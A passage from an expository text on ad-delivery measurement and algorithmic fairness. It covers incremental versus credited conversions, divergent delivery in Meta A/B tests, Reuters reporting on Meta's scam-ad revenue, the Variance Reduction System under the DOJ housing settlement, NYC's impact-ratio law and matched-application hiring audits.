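Across the five advertisers, the lift-based bidder produced 3,672 more actions than occurred without advertising, and the value-based bidder produced 1,406 more. The lift-based bidder also paid between 1.2% and 37.8% more for ad space, as the theory predicts. The results for advertiser 3 could easily be due to chance, but those for advertisers 4 and 5 are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

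Credited sales can overstate or understate what a campaign achieved. The value-based bidder got 240 credits from advertiser 3 for about 39 extra actions, and 500 from advertiser 5 for about 1,098. Because the errors go in both directions, they are hard to correct with a simple discount.

Later systems had similar results. In a field test reported in *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020), a lift-based bidder reached 71% more people than a conventional one but got 46% fewer clicks, so a manager who judged them by clicks would have switched off the lift-based one. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) reports that such a bidder achieved the lowest cost per incremental action, and that most demand-side platforms were still basing their bids on the chance of a credited action.

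A platform that sells its own ad space and charges by the view would not lose money so directly. But its customers compare it with its competitors, often by credited sales, and a switch from A to B would cut the credited sales in their reports from 105 to 30. The first platform to switch would look much worse than the others.

Xu, Shao and colleagues conclude that advertisers must change what they pay for. Each sale should earn credit in proportion to $\Delta p / p$, which is about one twenty-first of a sale for user A and two-thirds of a sale for user B. At $108 for a full credit, the expected payment for showing the advertisement would be 54 cents for A and $2.16 for B, the same as the lift-based bids. However, $\Delta p$ has to be estimated, since it never appears in anyone's records. If the platform estimates it, the platform benefits from a high figure, so the advertiser needs a way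 to check the estimate.

### When eBay switched its advertisements off

The most direct way to check whether advertisements cause the sales credited to them is to stop advertising to some people and see what they buy. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports such a test at eBay, which had been paying search engines to show an advertisement to people who searched for its name. When eBay stopped doing so on Yahoo and MSN, 99.5% of the traffic from the advertisement came instead through the free link to eBay on the same page.

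The company then switched off its other Google search advertisements in randomly chosen parts of the United States, and sales there barely fell. From this experiment, the researchers estimated the return on the advertising at −63%, a loss of 63 cents on every dollar, though with a wide margin of error. A conventional analysis, which compared sales with past spending on advertisements, had given an estimate of well over 1,000%. The advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers whose purchases didn't change. A less famous company would probably lose more traffic by giving up its advertisements, so the size of the loss may differ for other companies.

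Experiments are expensive, so analysts have tried comparing people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) tested whether this approach could reproduce the results of 663 randomised trials at Facebook, using ordinary records with more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes near the point of sale, such as purchases, the median increase was 5% in the trials, but 24% when estimated with one statistical method and 64% with another. Facebook had chosen who saw each advertisement partly by predicting who would respond, and the records were not detailed enough to correct for that selection.

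### An A/B test with two audiences

Many advertisers run experiments, but often of a kind that can't answer this question. In an A/B test, the platform divides users at random into two groups and runs a different advertisement in each. It then chooses which people in each group see the advertisement. The two sets of viewers can therefore differ despite the random split, a problem known as *divergent delivery*. In *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (2025), Braun and Schwartz warn that the result then mixes the effect of the advertisement with the effect of its audience.

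In this invented example, the second advertisement sells better to both regulars and newcomers. The platform predicts that the first will appeal to regulars and the second to newcomers, and delivers them accordingly.

| | Regulars who buy | Newcomers who buy | Regulars' share of views | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1 | 10% | 2% | 80% | 8.4% |
| Advertisement 2 | 11% | 3% | 30% | 5.4% |

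The advertiser sees conversion rates of 8.4% and 5.4% and drops the advertisement with the lower rate, even though it is the better one. If 9.5% of regulars and 1% of newcomers would have bought without any advertising, the advertisement it keeps brings in 6 extra conversions per 1,000 views, while the one it drops brings in 18.5.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is. Their ties to Meta gave them data that outsiders lack, but three of the five researchers are regular employees who own its stock, and a fourth works there part-time. They examined 181,890 A/B tests from spring 2025 and compared each test's audiences on 86 characteristics, including age, sex and the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise a user when it ranks advertisements. In 22% of the comparisons, the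 audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. For sex, a difference of that size would mean that one audience was 55% male and the other 45%.

Meta also offers Lift tests, which withhold the campaign from a randomly chosen control group. The auction runs as usual for people in that group, but when the campaign's advertisement wins, the platform removes it and shows the runner-up, so the delivery system treats both groups alike. Across 3,204 Lift tests, only 0.16% of comparisons between the groups showed a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. These tests therefore measure incremental conversions, at least for the audience that Meta chose to reach.

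Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful. An advertiser will run its next campaign through the same delivery system, so it wants to know how each version performs with the audience the system selects for it. This is a reasonable defence if the advertiser wants to predict credited sales. But they also state that A/B tests don't establish which version has the larger incremental effect. The advertiser in the example would correctly learn that the first version gets more credited sales, but would lose two-thirds of its incremental conversions by choosing it. To compare the incremental effects of two versions, it could run each as a Lift test with its own control group.

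The researchers dispute the view that A/B tests on such a platform can never isolate the effect of the advertisement itself. They found no imbalance when both versions had identical objectives, audiences, budgets, bids and placements. But only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions, and a search through two years of records found 17 more. They recommend, among other conditions, that the advertiser choose where the advertisement appears instead of letting the software place it on Facebook or Instagram.

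### When the platform writes the advertisement

Platforms, by contrast, are moving towards campaigns in which software makes more of these choices. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz came across one such tool in November 2025 while testing whether Meta would run advertisements for an obvious investment scam. His account appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. His advertisements asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year, and they reached the feeds of more than 20,000 users.

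Before Horwitz's ads ran, a Meta feature called Advantage+ offered him ten alternatives with new pictures and text. One promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although Horwitz had no system. Meta suggested that he approve all ten. It would then test them and spend his money on those that performed best. He declined, so it is not known which would have performed best. But the procedure he describes favours the ads that get the most response, and a false promise may well get more response than a true one.

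### Fraud that meets the objective

Lift-based bidding would not protect users from such advertisements, because incremental conversions, like credited sales, do not include harm to the viewer. An investment scam might even score very well on incremental conversions, since hardly anyone would have sent the money without seeing the advertisement.

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of reports based on internal Meta documents. According to one document, the company estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning advertisements with clear signs of fraud. According to another, it earned about $7 billion a year from them. Meta also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned products such as illegal casinos. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called this estimate "rough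 and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it, and said the documents presented a selective view of the company's approach.

Some of the harm comes from the delivery system itself. According to the documents, people who click on a scam advertisement are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match advertisements to each user's interests. This follows from an auction that favours advertisements with a high predicted response. The system treats a click as interest whether the person was curious, desperate or easily deceived, so people who fall for one scam become more exposed to the next. This is a side effect in the strict sense because it could happen without anyone at Meta wanting it, though the company knew about it once its staff had written it down. The reports don't include an estimate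 of how many more scam advertisements these users see.

The system also moved harm between countries. Taiwan made platforms verify the identity of all advertisers, and in Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed that advertiser's material more often to users elsewhere. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue and the harm both moved to those other countries. The software was spending the budget wherever it still could, but Meta's managers had decided which countries would have verification.

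### What Meta's managers chose

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If those systems accurately gave 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 900 would be fraudsters, yet all 1,000 could keep advertising. A lower threshold would stop more fraud but also block more honest businesses. Managers decide how to balance these errors when they set the threshold.

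Suspected fraudsters below the threshold had to pay more to win an auction, through what the documents call "penalty bids". Suppose two scammers each win clicks at $2, and one makes $5 from each click while the other makes $3. If the penalty raises the price to $4, only the second scammer drops out. Users then see half as many scam advertisements, but Meta's revenue from scams is unchanged, and the remaining scammer is the one who takes more from victims. Stone said the policy was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He added that tests in the months after it began showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

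According to other documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take steps that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. That sum included revenue lost when honest advertisements were blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. A document from November 2024 estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with higher legal risk, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. It also stated that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

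Meta also estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, although the documents indicate it could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue already came from advertisers the company considered verified.

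The best evidence that these decisions mattered comes from Meta's business in China, where companies can't reach local users through Facebook but can advertise to people abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special enforcement team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and let in new advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Fraudsters may also have changed their methods, but the delivery system alone can't easily explain such a sharp fall and rise. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

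A regulator in Japan used searches of Meta's public library of advertisements as a proxy for the amount of fraud. Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up. Within a few months, the searches returned almost no scams. Stone said this was not misleading, because the company deleted the advertisements from its platforms too. The deletions did protect some users, but searches for popular terms no longer gave a fair sample of the advertisements that remained. Meta later included the method in a playbook for other countries.

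### The proceedings against Meta

In December 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it "knowingly and intentionally" exposed users to fraud and profited from scams. Meta strongly disagrees with the allegations. The suit cites the Reuters reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

A year later, on 3 December 2026, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. The Commission's investigation showed that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of views in the EU, exposing users to a risk of severe financial losses. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. The preliminary findings concern how Meta assessed and reduced the risk from scam advertisements, so they are mainly a judgement on the company's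 management rather than on its delivery algorithm.

Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and that the Commission found the risk stayed largely the same throughout. The Commission also found that Meta had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk, and that users lacked adequate tools for reporting them. The Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind its advertisements.

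Meta rejects the findings and can respond before any final decision. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. That revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in penalties that one of the internal documents had anticipated.

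In its defence, Meta points out that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so it does not measure how many scams the company missed. Estimating that number would require a random sample of the advertisements users saw.

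## When a fairness measure becomes the target

A regulator who finds a fault in an advertising or hiring system needs a remedy that somebody can check, which usually means choosing a numerical measure. That measure becomes a new specification, which a company can meet without achieving what the regulator wanted. This problem arises in the US government's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements and in a New York City law on hiring tools.

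### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing advertising system discriminated against Facebook users in violation of the Fair Housing Act. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta had to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Act. It also stopped using a tool that aimed housing advertisements at people who resembled other users, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, which put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. Meta chose to extend the VRS to employment and credit advertisements.

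RTTNews' *Meta US Dept of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads* quotes Meta as saying the aim was for the mix of ages, sexes and estimated races in an advertisement's "overall audience" to match that of the people eligible to see it. The targets leave out age, and they count impressions (the number of times an advertisement appears on a screen) instead of the people who see it.

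### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out how Meta calculates its compliance. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. The *eligible ratio* for a group is its share of all the impressions that this audience received from all advertisers over those 30 days. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the impressions of the advertisement in question. Write $E_g$ and $D_g$ for the two ratios for group $g$. Then

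$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} |E_g - D_g|$$

Variance here, unlike in ordinary statistics, means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for an advertisement's delivery ratios to match the eligible ratios. Suppose the eligible ratios are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% White and 10% other, and the delivery ratios are 30%, 18%, 44% and 8%. The differences are 10, 2, 6 and 2 percentage points, which add up to 20. The variance is half of that, 10%, because each moved impression changes two groups' shares.

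Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report, and for race, which it estimates. The table shows the share of housing advertisements that had to fall within each limit by the end of 2023.

| Limit on variance | Advertisements with at least 300 impressions | Advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
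| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Meta had to reach these shares in stages. For race at the 10% limit, the target for the larger advertisements rose from 72.2% in April 2023 to 76.1% in August and 81.0% in December, according to a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court (2023).

### How the system changes a bid

While a housing advertisement runs, the VRS repeatedly measures the advertisement's variance and changes the advertiser's bid in later auctions through a *VRS multiplier*. In the earlier auction example, an employer's $2.00 bid gave its job advertisement a total value of 0.025 for one woman, and it lost to a rival advertisement with a total value of 0.030. A multiplier of 1.3 would raise the bid to $2.60 and the total value to 0.031, so the woman would see the job advertisement.

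A trained model uses the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user to predict whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to bring the two ratios together. The system does not look up the user's sex or race. Meta doesn't tell the advertiser about the multiplier or how it affects the price.

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, checks the results. Every four months it receives total impressions by group for each housing advertisement, recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets. It receives no cost data. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse runs no advertisements of its own and can't see Meta's underlying data, so it can find a mistake in the arithmetic more easily than a mistake in the counts.

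### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Meta does not ask its US users for their race, so the VRS relies on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two stand-ins for race. The method starts with the racial make-up of people who have a given surname, then adjusts it according to where the person lives. For race $r$, surname $s$ and area $a$,

$$P(r \mid s, a) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(a \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(a \mid r')}$$

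The formula assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in an area whatever their surname. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in a certain ZIP code. The odds that someone with that name and ZIP code is Black are then 2 to 1 (0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1), a probability of 67%. Meta assigns a person to the most probable group using a threshold of 50%, so it counts everyone with this name and ZIP code as Black, although a third of them are White.

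Errors in classifying users by race can hide a disparity. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half White, and the method misclassifies one in five members of each group as belonging to the other. If 65% of an advertisement's impressions go to Black users, the true variance is 15%. But the measured Black share is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59%, so the measured variance is only 9% and the advertisement passes.

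That calculation assumes that the platform treats misclassified people like others of their actual race. If it instead steers advertisements by neighbourhood, it may treat them like members of the group BISG assigns them to, and the measured variance could exceed the true variance. Imana and colleagues cite evidence that such methods can be highly inaccurate and that ignoring the errors may mean underestimating disparities. Guidehouse accepted that the choice of threshold might affect the results but considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice.

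Meta also adds random noise to the impression counts before the system uses them, to protect users' privacy. Imana and colleagues complain that Meta has not disclosed how much noise it adds, and that any discrepancy an outsider finds could be attributed to the noise.

### What the targets allow

Imana and colleagues found three gaps in the settlement. The most basic is that one person can account for many impressions. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero. They recommend measuring *reach*, the number of different people who see the advertisement.

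Another gap is that every advertisement counts equally towards the 81% target, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, and Meta may choose which 19% miss the limit. The researchers examined how much this could matter using a sample of almost 33,000 political advertisements from Meta's public library, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of advertisements accounted for 78.9% of those impressions, compared with 19% for a random selection. At the 5% limit, which 39% of advertisements may miss, the largest 39% accounted for 90.3%.

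These figures assume that spending on housing advertisements is as concentrated as spending on political ones. They also describe only what a guarantee would fail to cover. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* states that the VRS will operate on all housing advertisements, so a large campaign should still get adjusted bids even if the targets don't require those adjustments to work. Imana and colleagues present no evidence that Meta favoured small campaigns or reduced variance by repeating advertisements to the same people. A reviewer could check whether Meta favoured small campaigns by comparing the sizes of the campaigns that met the limits with those that didn't.

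The last gap is *levelling down*, which means making groups equal by worsening the better-off group's outcome without helping the other group. In the auction example, the employer won the auction to show the job to a man with an estimated action rate of 1.5% and lost the one for a woman at 1.0%. Raising the bid for the woman shows the job to both. Multiplying the bid for the man by 0.8 gives a total value of 0.029, so the employer loses that auction too and neither user sees the job. Both changes treat the two users equally, and the variance formula gives the same result for each.

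The formula also protects small groups poorly, because its limit is an absolute number of percentage points. If 8% of the eligible impressions belong to a group and an advertisement never reaches it, the variance can be as low as 8%, within the 10% limit. The formula can also fail to detect the exclusion of people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose the eligible impressions are split equally between Black men, Black women, White men and White women, but an advertisement goes only to Black men and White women, half to each. Its variance is zero for both sex and race, even though no Black woman has seen it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the US non-profit Upturn, criticises the VRS for ignoring such combinations, as well as traits such as disability and national origin.

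Ebadolahi also argues that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier ad delivery, but the eligible ratio does. Suppose 500 men and 500 women are eligible for an advertisement. Over the past month, the men saw an average of 60 advertisements each and the women 40. The eligible ratio for men is then 60%, and the system aims to give them 60% of the impressions. Some of that difference may reflect time spent on the platform. But to the extent that the auction caused it, the remedy's definition of fairness includes the skew.

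### The system in use

To measure what the VRS does, Imana and colleagues bought the same advertisement twice and labelled only one copy as housing, which switches the system on. Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and a financial product. They repeated each test on three audiences and ran separate experiments for race and sex, which made 36 pairs. Each advertisement had a budget of $20 over 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

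The system reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 advertisements in the race experiments, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 advertisements without the system.

This comparison is partly circular. Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the advertisements with the VRS switched on, and those advertisements were bound to lie close to their own average. However, a separate check supports the estimate. The average was 42% Black and 45% male, and the people on the researchers' uploaded lists whom Meta matched to accounts were 43% Black and 45% male. The test also did not depend on BISG, because the researchers inferred race from voter records and location. In this setting at least, errors in Meta's estimates did not stop the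 system from moving the actual racial mix in the right direction.

With the system switched on, the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. The paired copies ran on different audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. Competition from other advertisers could therefore explain some of the difference in any single pair, but this should matter less over 36 pairs.

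A remedy can reduce an ad's total reach without levelling down. Suppose an advertiser has $20, and reaching a person costs 1 cent in one group and 1.5 cents in another. Without a remedy, the advertiser reaches 1,400 people in the cheaper group and 400 in the more expensive one. If it instead reaches 800 in each, it spends the same $20 and reaches 200 fewer people in total, but twice as many in the more expensive group. A regulator might well accept that trade-off.

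The hair-product results are harder to defend. Imana and colleagues examined them closely because the advertisement tended to go to Black users and women when the system was off. In four of the six comparisons, both groups saw less of it with the system on (Black and White users in one, women and men in the other three). In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other. Six comparisons using one advertisement can't show how often this happens. The researchers also corrected an error in the figures for men after publication, though they say it did not change their conclusions.

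Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on what the Justice Department wanted the settlement to achieve. If it wanted only to make the proportions match, the system did what it was meant to do, and the lost reach is a side effect. If it wanted people who had been missing housing advertisements to see more of them, showing fewer to both groups meets the specification without achieving the goal. This could happen without Meta planning it, because training a model to reduce variance does not favor showing more advertisements to one group over showing fewer to the other.

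### Job and credit advertisements

The researchers also labelled the hair-product advertisement as an employment or credit ad. The table shows the share of its recipients who were Black in each of three audiences.

| Label | Black share |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Measured against the estimated eligible ratio of 42%, the employment and credit versions had a variance of about 13% to 18%, still above the limit for housing. Meta says it uses the same framework in all three areas, but the settlement set no targets for employment and credit, which Meta added voluntarily. Imana and colleagues infer that Meta applies looser standards to those two areas. They tested only one advertisement, so the result is an early warning and can't be generalized to all job and credit advertising. But because of it, the strong results for housing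 can't be taken as evidence that Meta has corrected the job advertisements described earlier.

Neither the paper nor Ebadolahi's explainer includes a response from Meta. There appears to be no public account of whether Meta has kept the VRS running, or to what standard, since June 2026, when court oversight was due to end. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, last verified Meta's rule on labelling special categories of advertisement on 9 July 2026, but a label doesn't show what happens to an advertisement's bids.

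### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested the simpler remedy of splitting the budget into a separate campaign for each group. They spent $5 each on campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under Meta's VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

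Equal spending does not guarantee equal reach, and the researchers offer the method as a demonstration rather than a finished solution. It is also unclear who could use it. Google's *Housing in personalized advertising* bars advertisers in the United States and Canada from targeting housing ads by sex, age or ZIP code. Meta limits or removes similar options for housing, employment and financial ads, according to a copy of its terms held by ConductAtlas. The rules that stop a landlord from excluding women also stop a well-meaning one from reserving half the budget for them. The platform could split the budget on the advertiser's behalf, but to do so by race it would need an estimate such as BISG, with the same errors as before.

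The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke could split its budget between men and women because its campaign for small businesses was outside these categories. In the click-maximising version, an even split still gave men more impressions because women cost more to reach. At those prices, the agency would have needed to spend about 52% of the money on women to get an equal number of impressions. Corpus and Koenecke therefore recommend updating the budgets as prices change.

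In the version that maximised conversions, the same remedy, an equal budget, raised men's share of impressions from 48.6% to 52.6%, replacing a small skew towards women with a larger one towards men. Campaigns that combined one sex with the users Google had not labelled came closer to an even split, with 49.4% of impressions going to men.

Google does not let advertisers target unlabelled users alone, so the agency alternated between two arrangements. One paired a campaign for women with a campaign for men and unlabelled users, and the other reversed the sexes. Including unlabelled users gave the agency less control over who saw the advertisement. At the size of the original click-maximising campaign, the single-sex campaigns would have shown the advertisement to more than 4,000 additional women, compared with about 400 for the campaigns that included unlabelled users.

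Both forms of splitting cost more per impression than the original campaign. This doesn't contradict the experiment on Meta, which compared against the VRS rather than against no remedy. The Google trial was short and ran the single-sex and mixed campaigns simultaneously as parts of one design, so it gives only a rough idea of what either would cost on its own.

### New York's impact ratio

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

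The usual benchmark is the *four-fifths rule* from US federal guidelines of 1978, which treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. It is a rule of thumb, and a smaller gap can still be unlawful. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. Employers still have a reason to aim for 0.8, since a lower ratio risks bad publicity and lawsuits. Unlike the VRS targets, the law requires results for combinations of sex and race, so an auditor would notice a tool that rejected only Black women.

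Few employers have published the required documents. In a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for them, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that published nothing may still have complied, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor result could conclude that its tool falls outside the law, so the published ratios may look better than the unpublished ones.

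New York City did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received very few, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them.

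### Passing more people, hiring the same ones

Even an employer that follows the law can improve its impact ratio without changing whom it hires. In this invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for 20 jobs, and a tool scores them. With a high cut-off, women's impact ratio is 0.50. When the employer lowers the cut-off, the ratio rises to 0.85. But its recruiters can't interview all 1,480 people who now pass, so they still interview only the 100 with the highest scores.

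| Stage | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with the high cut-off | 300 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Pass with the low cut-off | 800 | 680 | 0.85 |
| Interviewed, either way | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Hired, either way | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The city's rules have a separate measure for tools that give scores, which compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure could miss the problem. If 550 of the men and 450 of the women score above the median, the ratio is 0.82, even though men hold four-fifths of the places at the top of the list, from which interviewees are chosen.

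There is no public evidence that employers have done this deliberately. Lowering a cut-off can also be a real improvement, because many more women get a chance if recruiters ignore the scores and consider everyone who passes. The ratio can't show whether recruiters do so, because it depends only on the screening stage.

The employer could also level down by keeping the original cut-off and rejecting another 113 men. It would then pass 187 men and the same 150 women, for a ratio of 0.80, and no woman would be better off.

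Applying the ratio to hires would be closer to what legislators presumably wanted, but employers often hire too few people for the ratio to be reliable. If an employer with equal numbers of male and female applicants hires 11 men and 9 women, the ratio is 0.82. If one more of those jobs had gone to a man instead of a woman, it would be 0.67.

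## Detecting the fault in a running system

Few employers publish their impact ratios, but anyone can learn something about how a company treats applicants by applying for its jobs. Investigators who obtain a lender's records can see whether its borrowers repaid, and the lender can track its model from month to month. Outsiders' methods are good at finding unequal treatment but poor at showing that a proxy has diverged from the goal it stands for.

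### Applicants who don't exist

In a matched-application audit, an investigator sends employers invented applications that show equal qualifications but differ in a trait such as the race suggested by the applicant's name. Because the investigator assigns the names at random, a consistent gap in replies must come from how employers respond to the names.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, provides the template. The researchers applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 large companies. A company's jobs were all in different counties, so that a single prejudiced manager could not decide its result. For each job, they sent up to eight applications in four pairs, with a day or two between pairs to avoid suspicion. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers varied sex,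 age, schooling and work history at random, then recorded which applicants the employer tried to contact within 30 days.

Across more than 83,000 applications, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A study with only a few applications to each company would not have detected these differences between companies.

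A racial gap in replies could come from recruiters, screening tools or both. To test whether software contributed, Kline and colleagues compared companies that used different application systems. Outside providers ran these systems for 83 of the 108 companies. The racial gap had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across systems. Squaring this figure and the standard deviation across companies shows that systems account for about 10% of the variation between companies. (The paper prints a far smaller share, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Kline and colleagues conclude that the systems were not an important cause of the differences between companies.

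That result doesn't rule out bias in the software. If every system had penalised Black names equally, comparing systems would have shown no difference. Companies with the same system may also switch on different features, as Workday says its customers do. Where an employer required a personality test or other assessment, the researchers supplied answers that would pass, so a test that unfairly failed real Black applicants would not have affected the results. The study came out in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A tester could learn more by applying to the same employers before and after they adopt a tool, and to similar employers that change nothing over the same period.

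This design also can't detect most stand-ins for race. Random assignment gives Black and White names the same mix of schools and work histories, so a tool that ignores names but marks down graduates of historically Black colleges would treat the two sets of invented applicants alike while rejecting more real Black applicants. A tester can vary the college instead, but has to guess which input matters. The audit also can't show whether the employer is choosing good workers, because the invented applicants never start work.

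### How many applications it takes

Suppose a tester expects callback rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ for two groups. The usual standards are a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists and an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting a gap of the expected size. These standards supply the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of applications per group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

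Detecting a difference between callback rates of 10% and 8% requires 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 applications per group and 6,400 in all. Detecting a difference between 10% and 9% requires about 13,500 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

Kline and colleagues sent each company at most about 500 applications per group. By this formula, that is enough to detect a gap of seven or eight points reliably, although pairing applicants within the same job improves the precision somewhat. They improved on this by using the results from all 108 companies to estimate how common discrimination was. They then set the threshold for naming a company so that they expected no more than 5% of those named to be innocent. They identified 23 companies, which accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

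A regulator could use such a list to decide whom to investigate. Kline and colleagues think it unclear whether the statistics alone would win a lawsuit, and they note that the legal standing of US organisations that test employers this way is unresolved. The study also lost some companies when new technical barriers in their job portals blocked the researchers' applications. Someone who suspects a particular vendor's tool could pool applications across the vendor's customers to get a large enough sample, provided the customers use the tool in the same way.

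### How the accepted applicants turned out

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) points out that a lender whose algorithm doesn't use race can still disadvantage a group by systematically misjudging its risk. An investigator with the lender's decision records could compare approval rates for Black and White applicants with similar incomes and credit histories, but this comparison will show no disparity if the investigator adjusts for every input the algorithm uses.

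The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which looks at results instead. If a lender sets a higher bar for one group, the members of that group who only just clear it should repay more often than people from other groups who only just clear theirs. The test compares these marginal applicants, but lenders don't record which applicants were marginal, so many studies have compared the average repayment rates of everyone accepted from each group.

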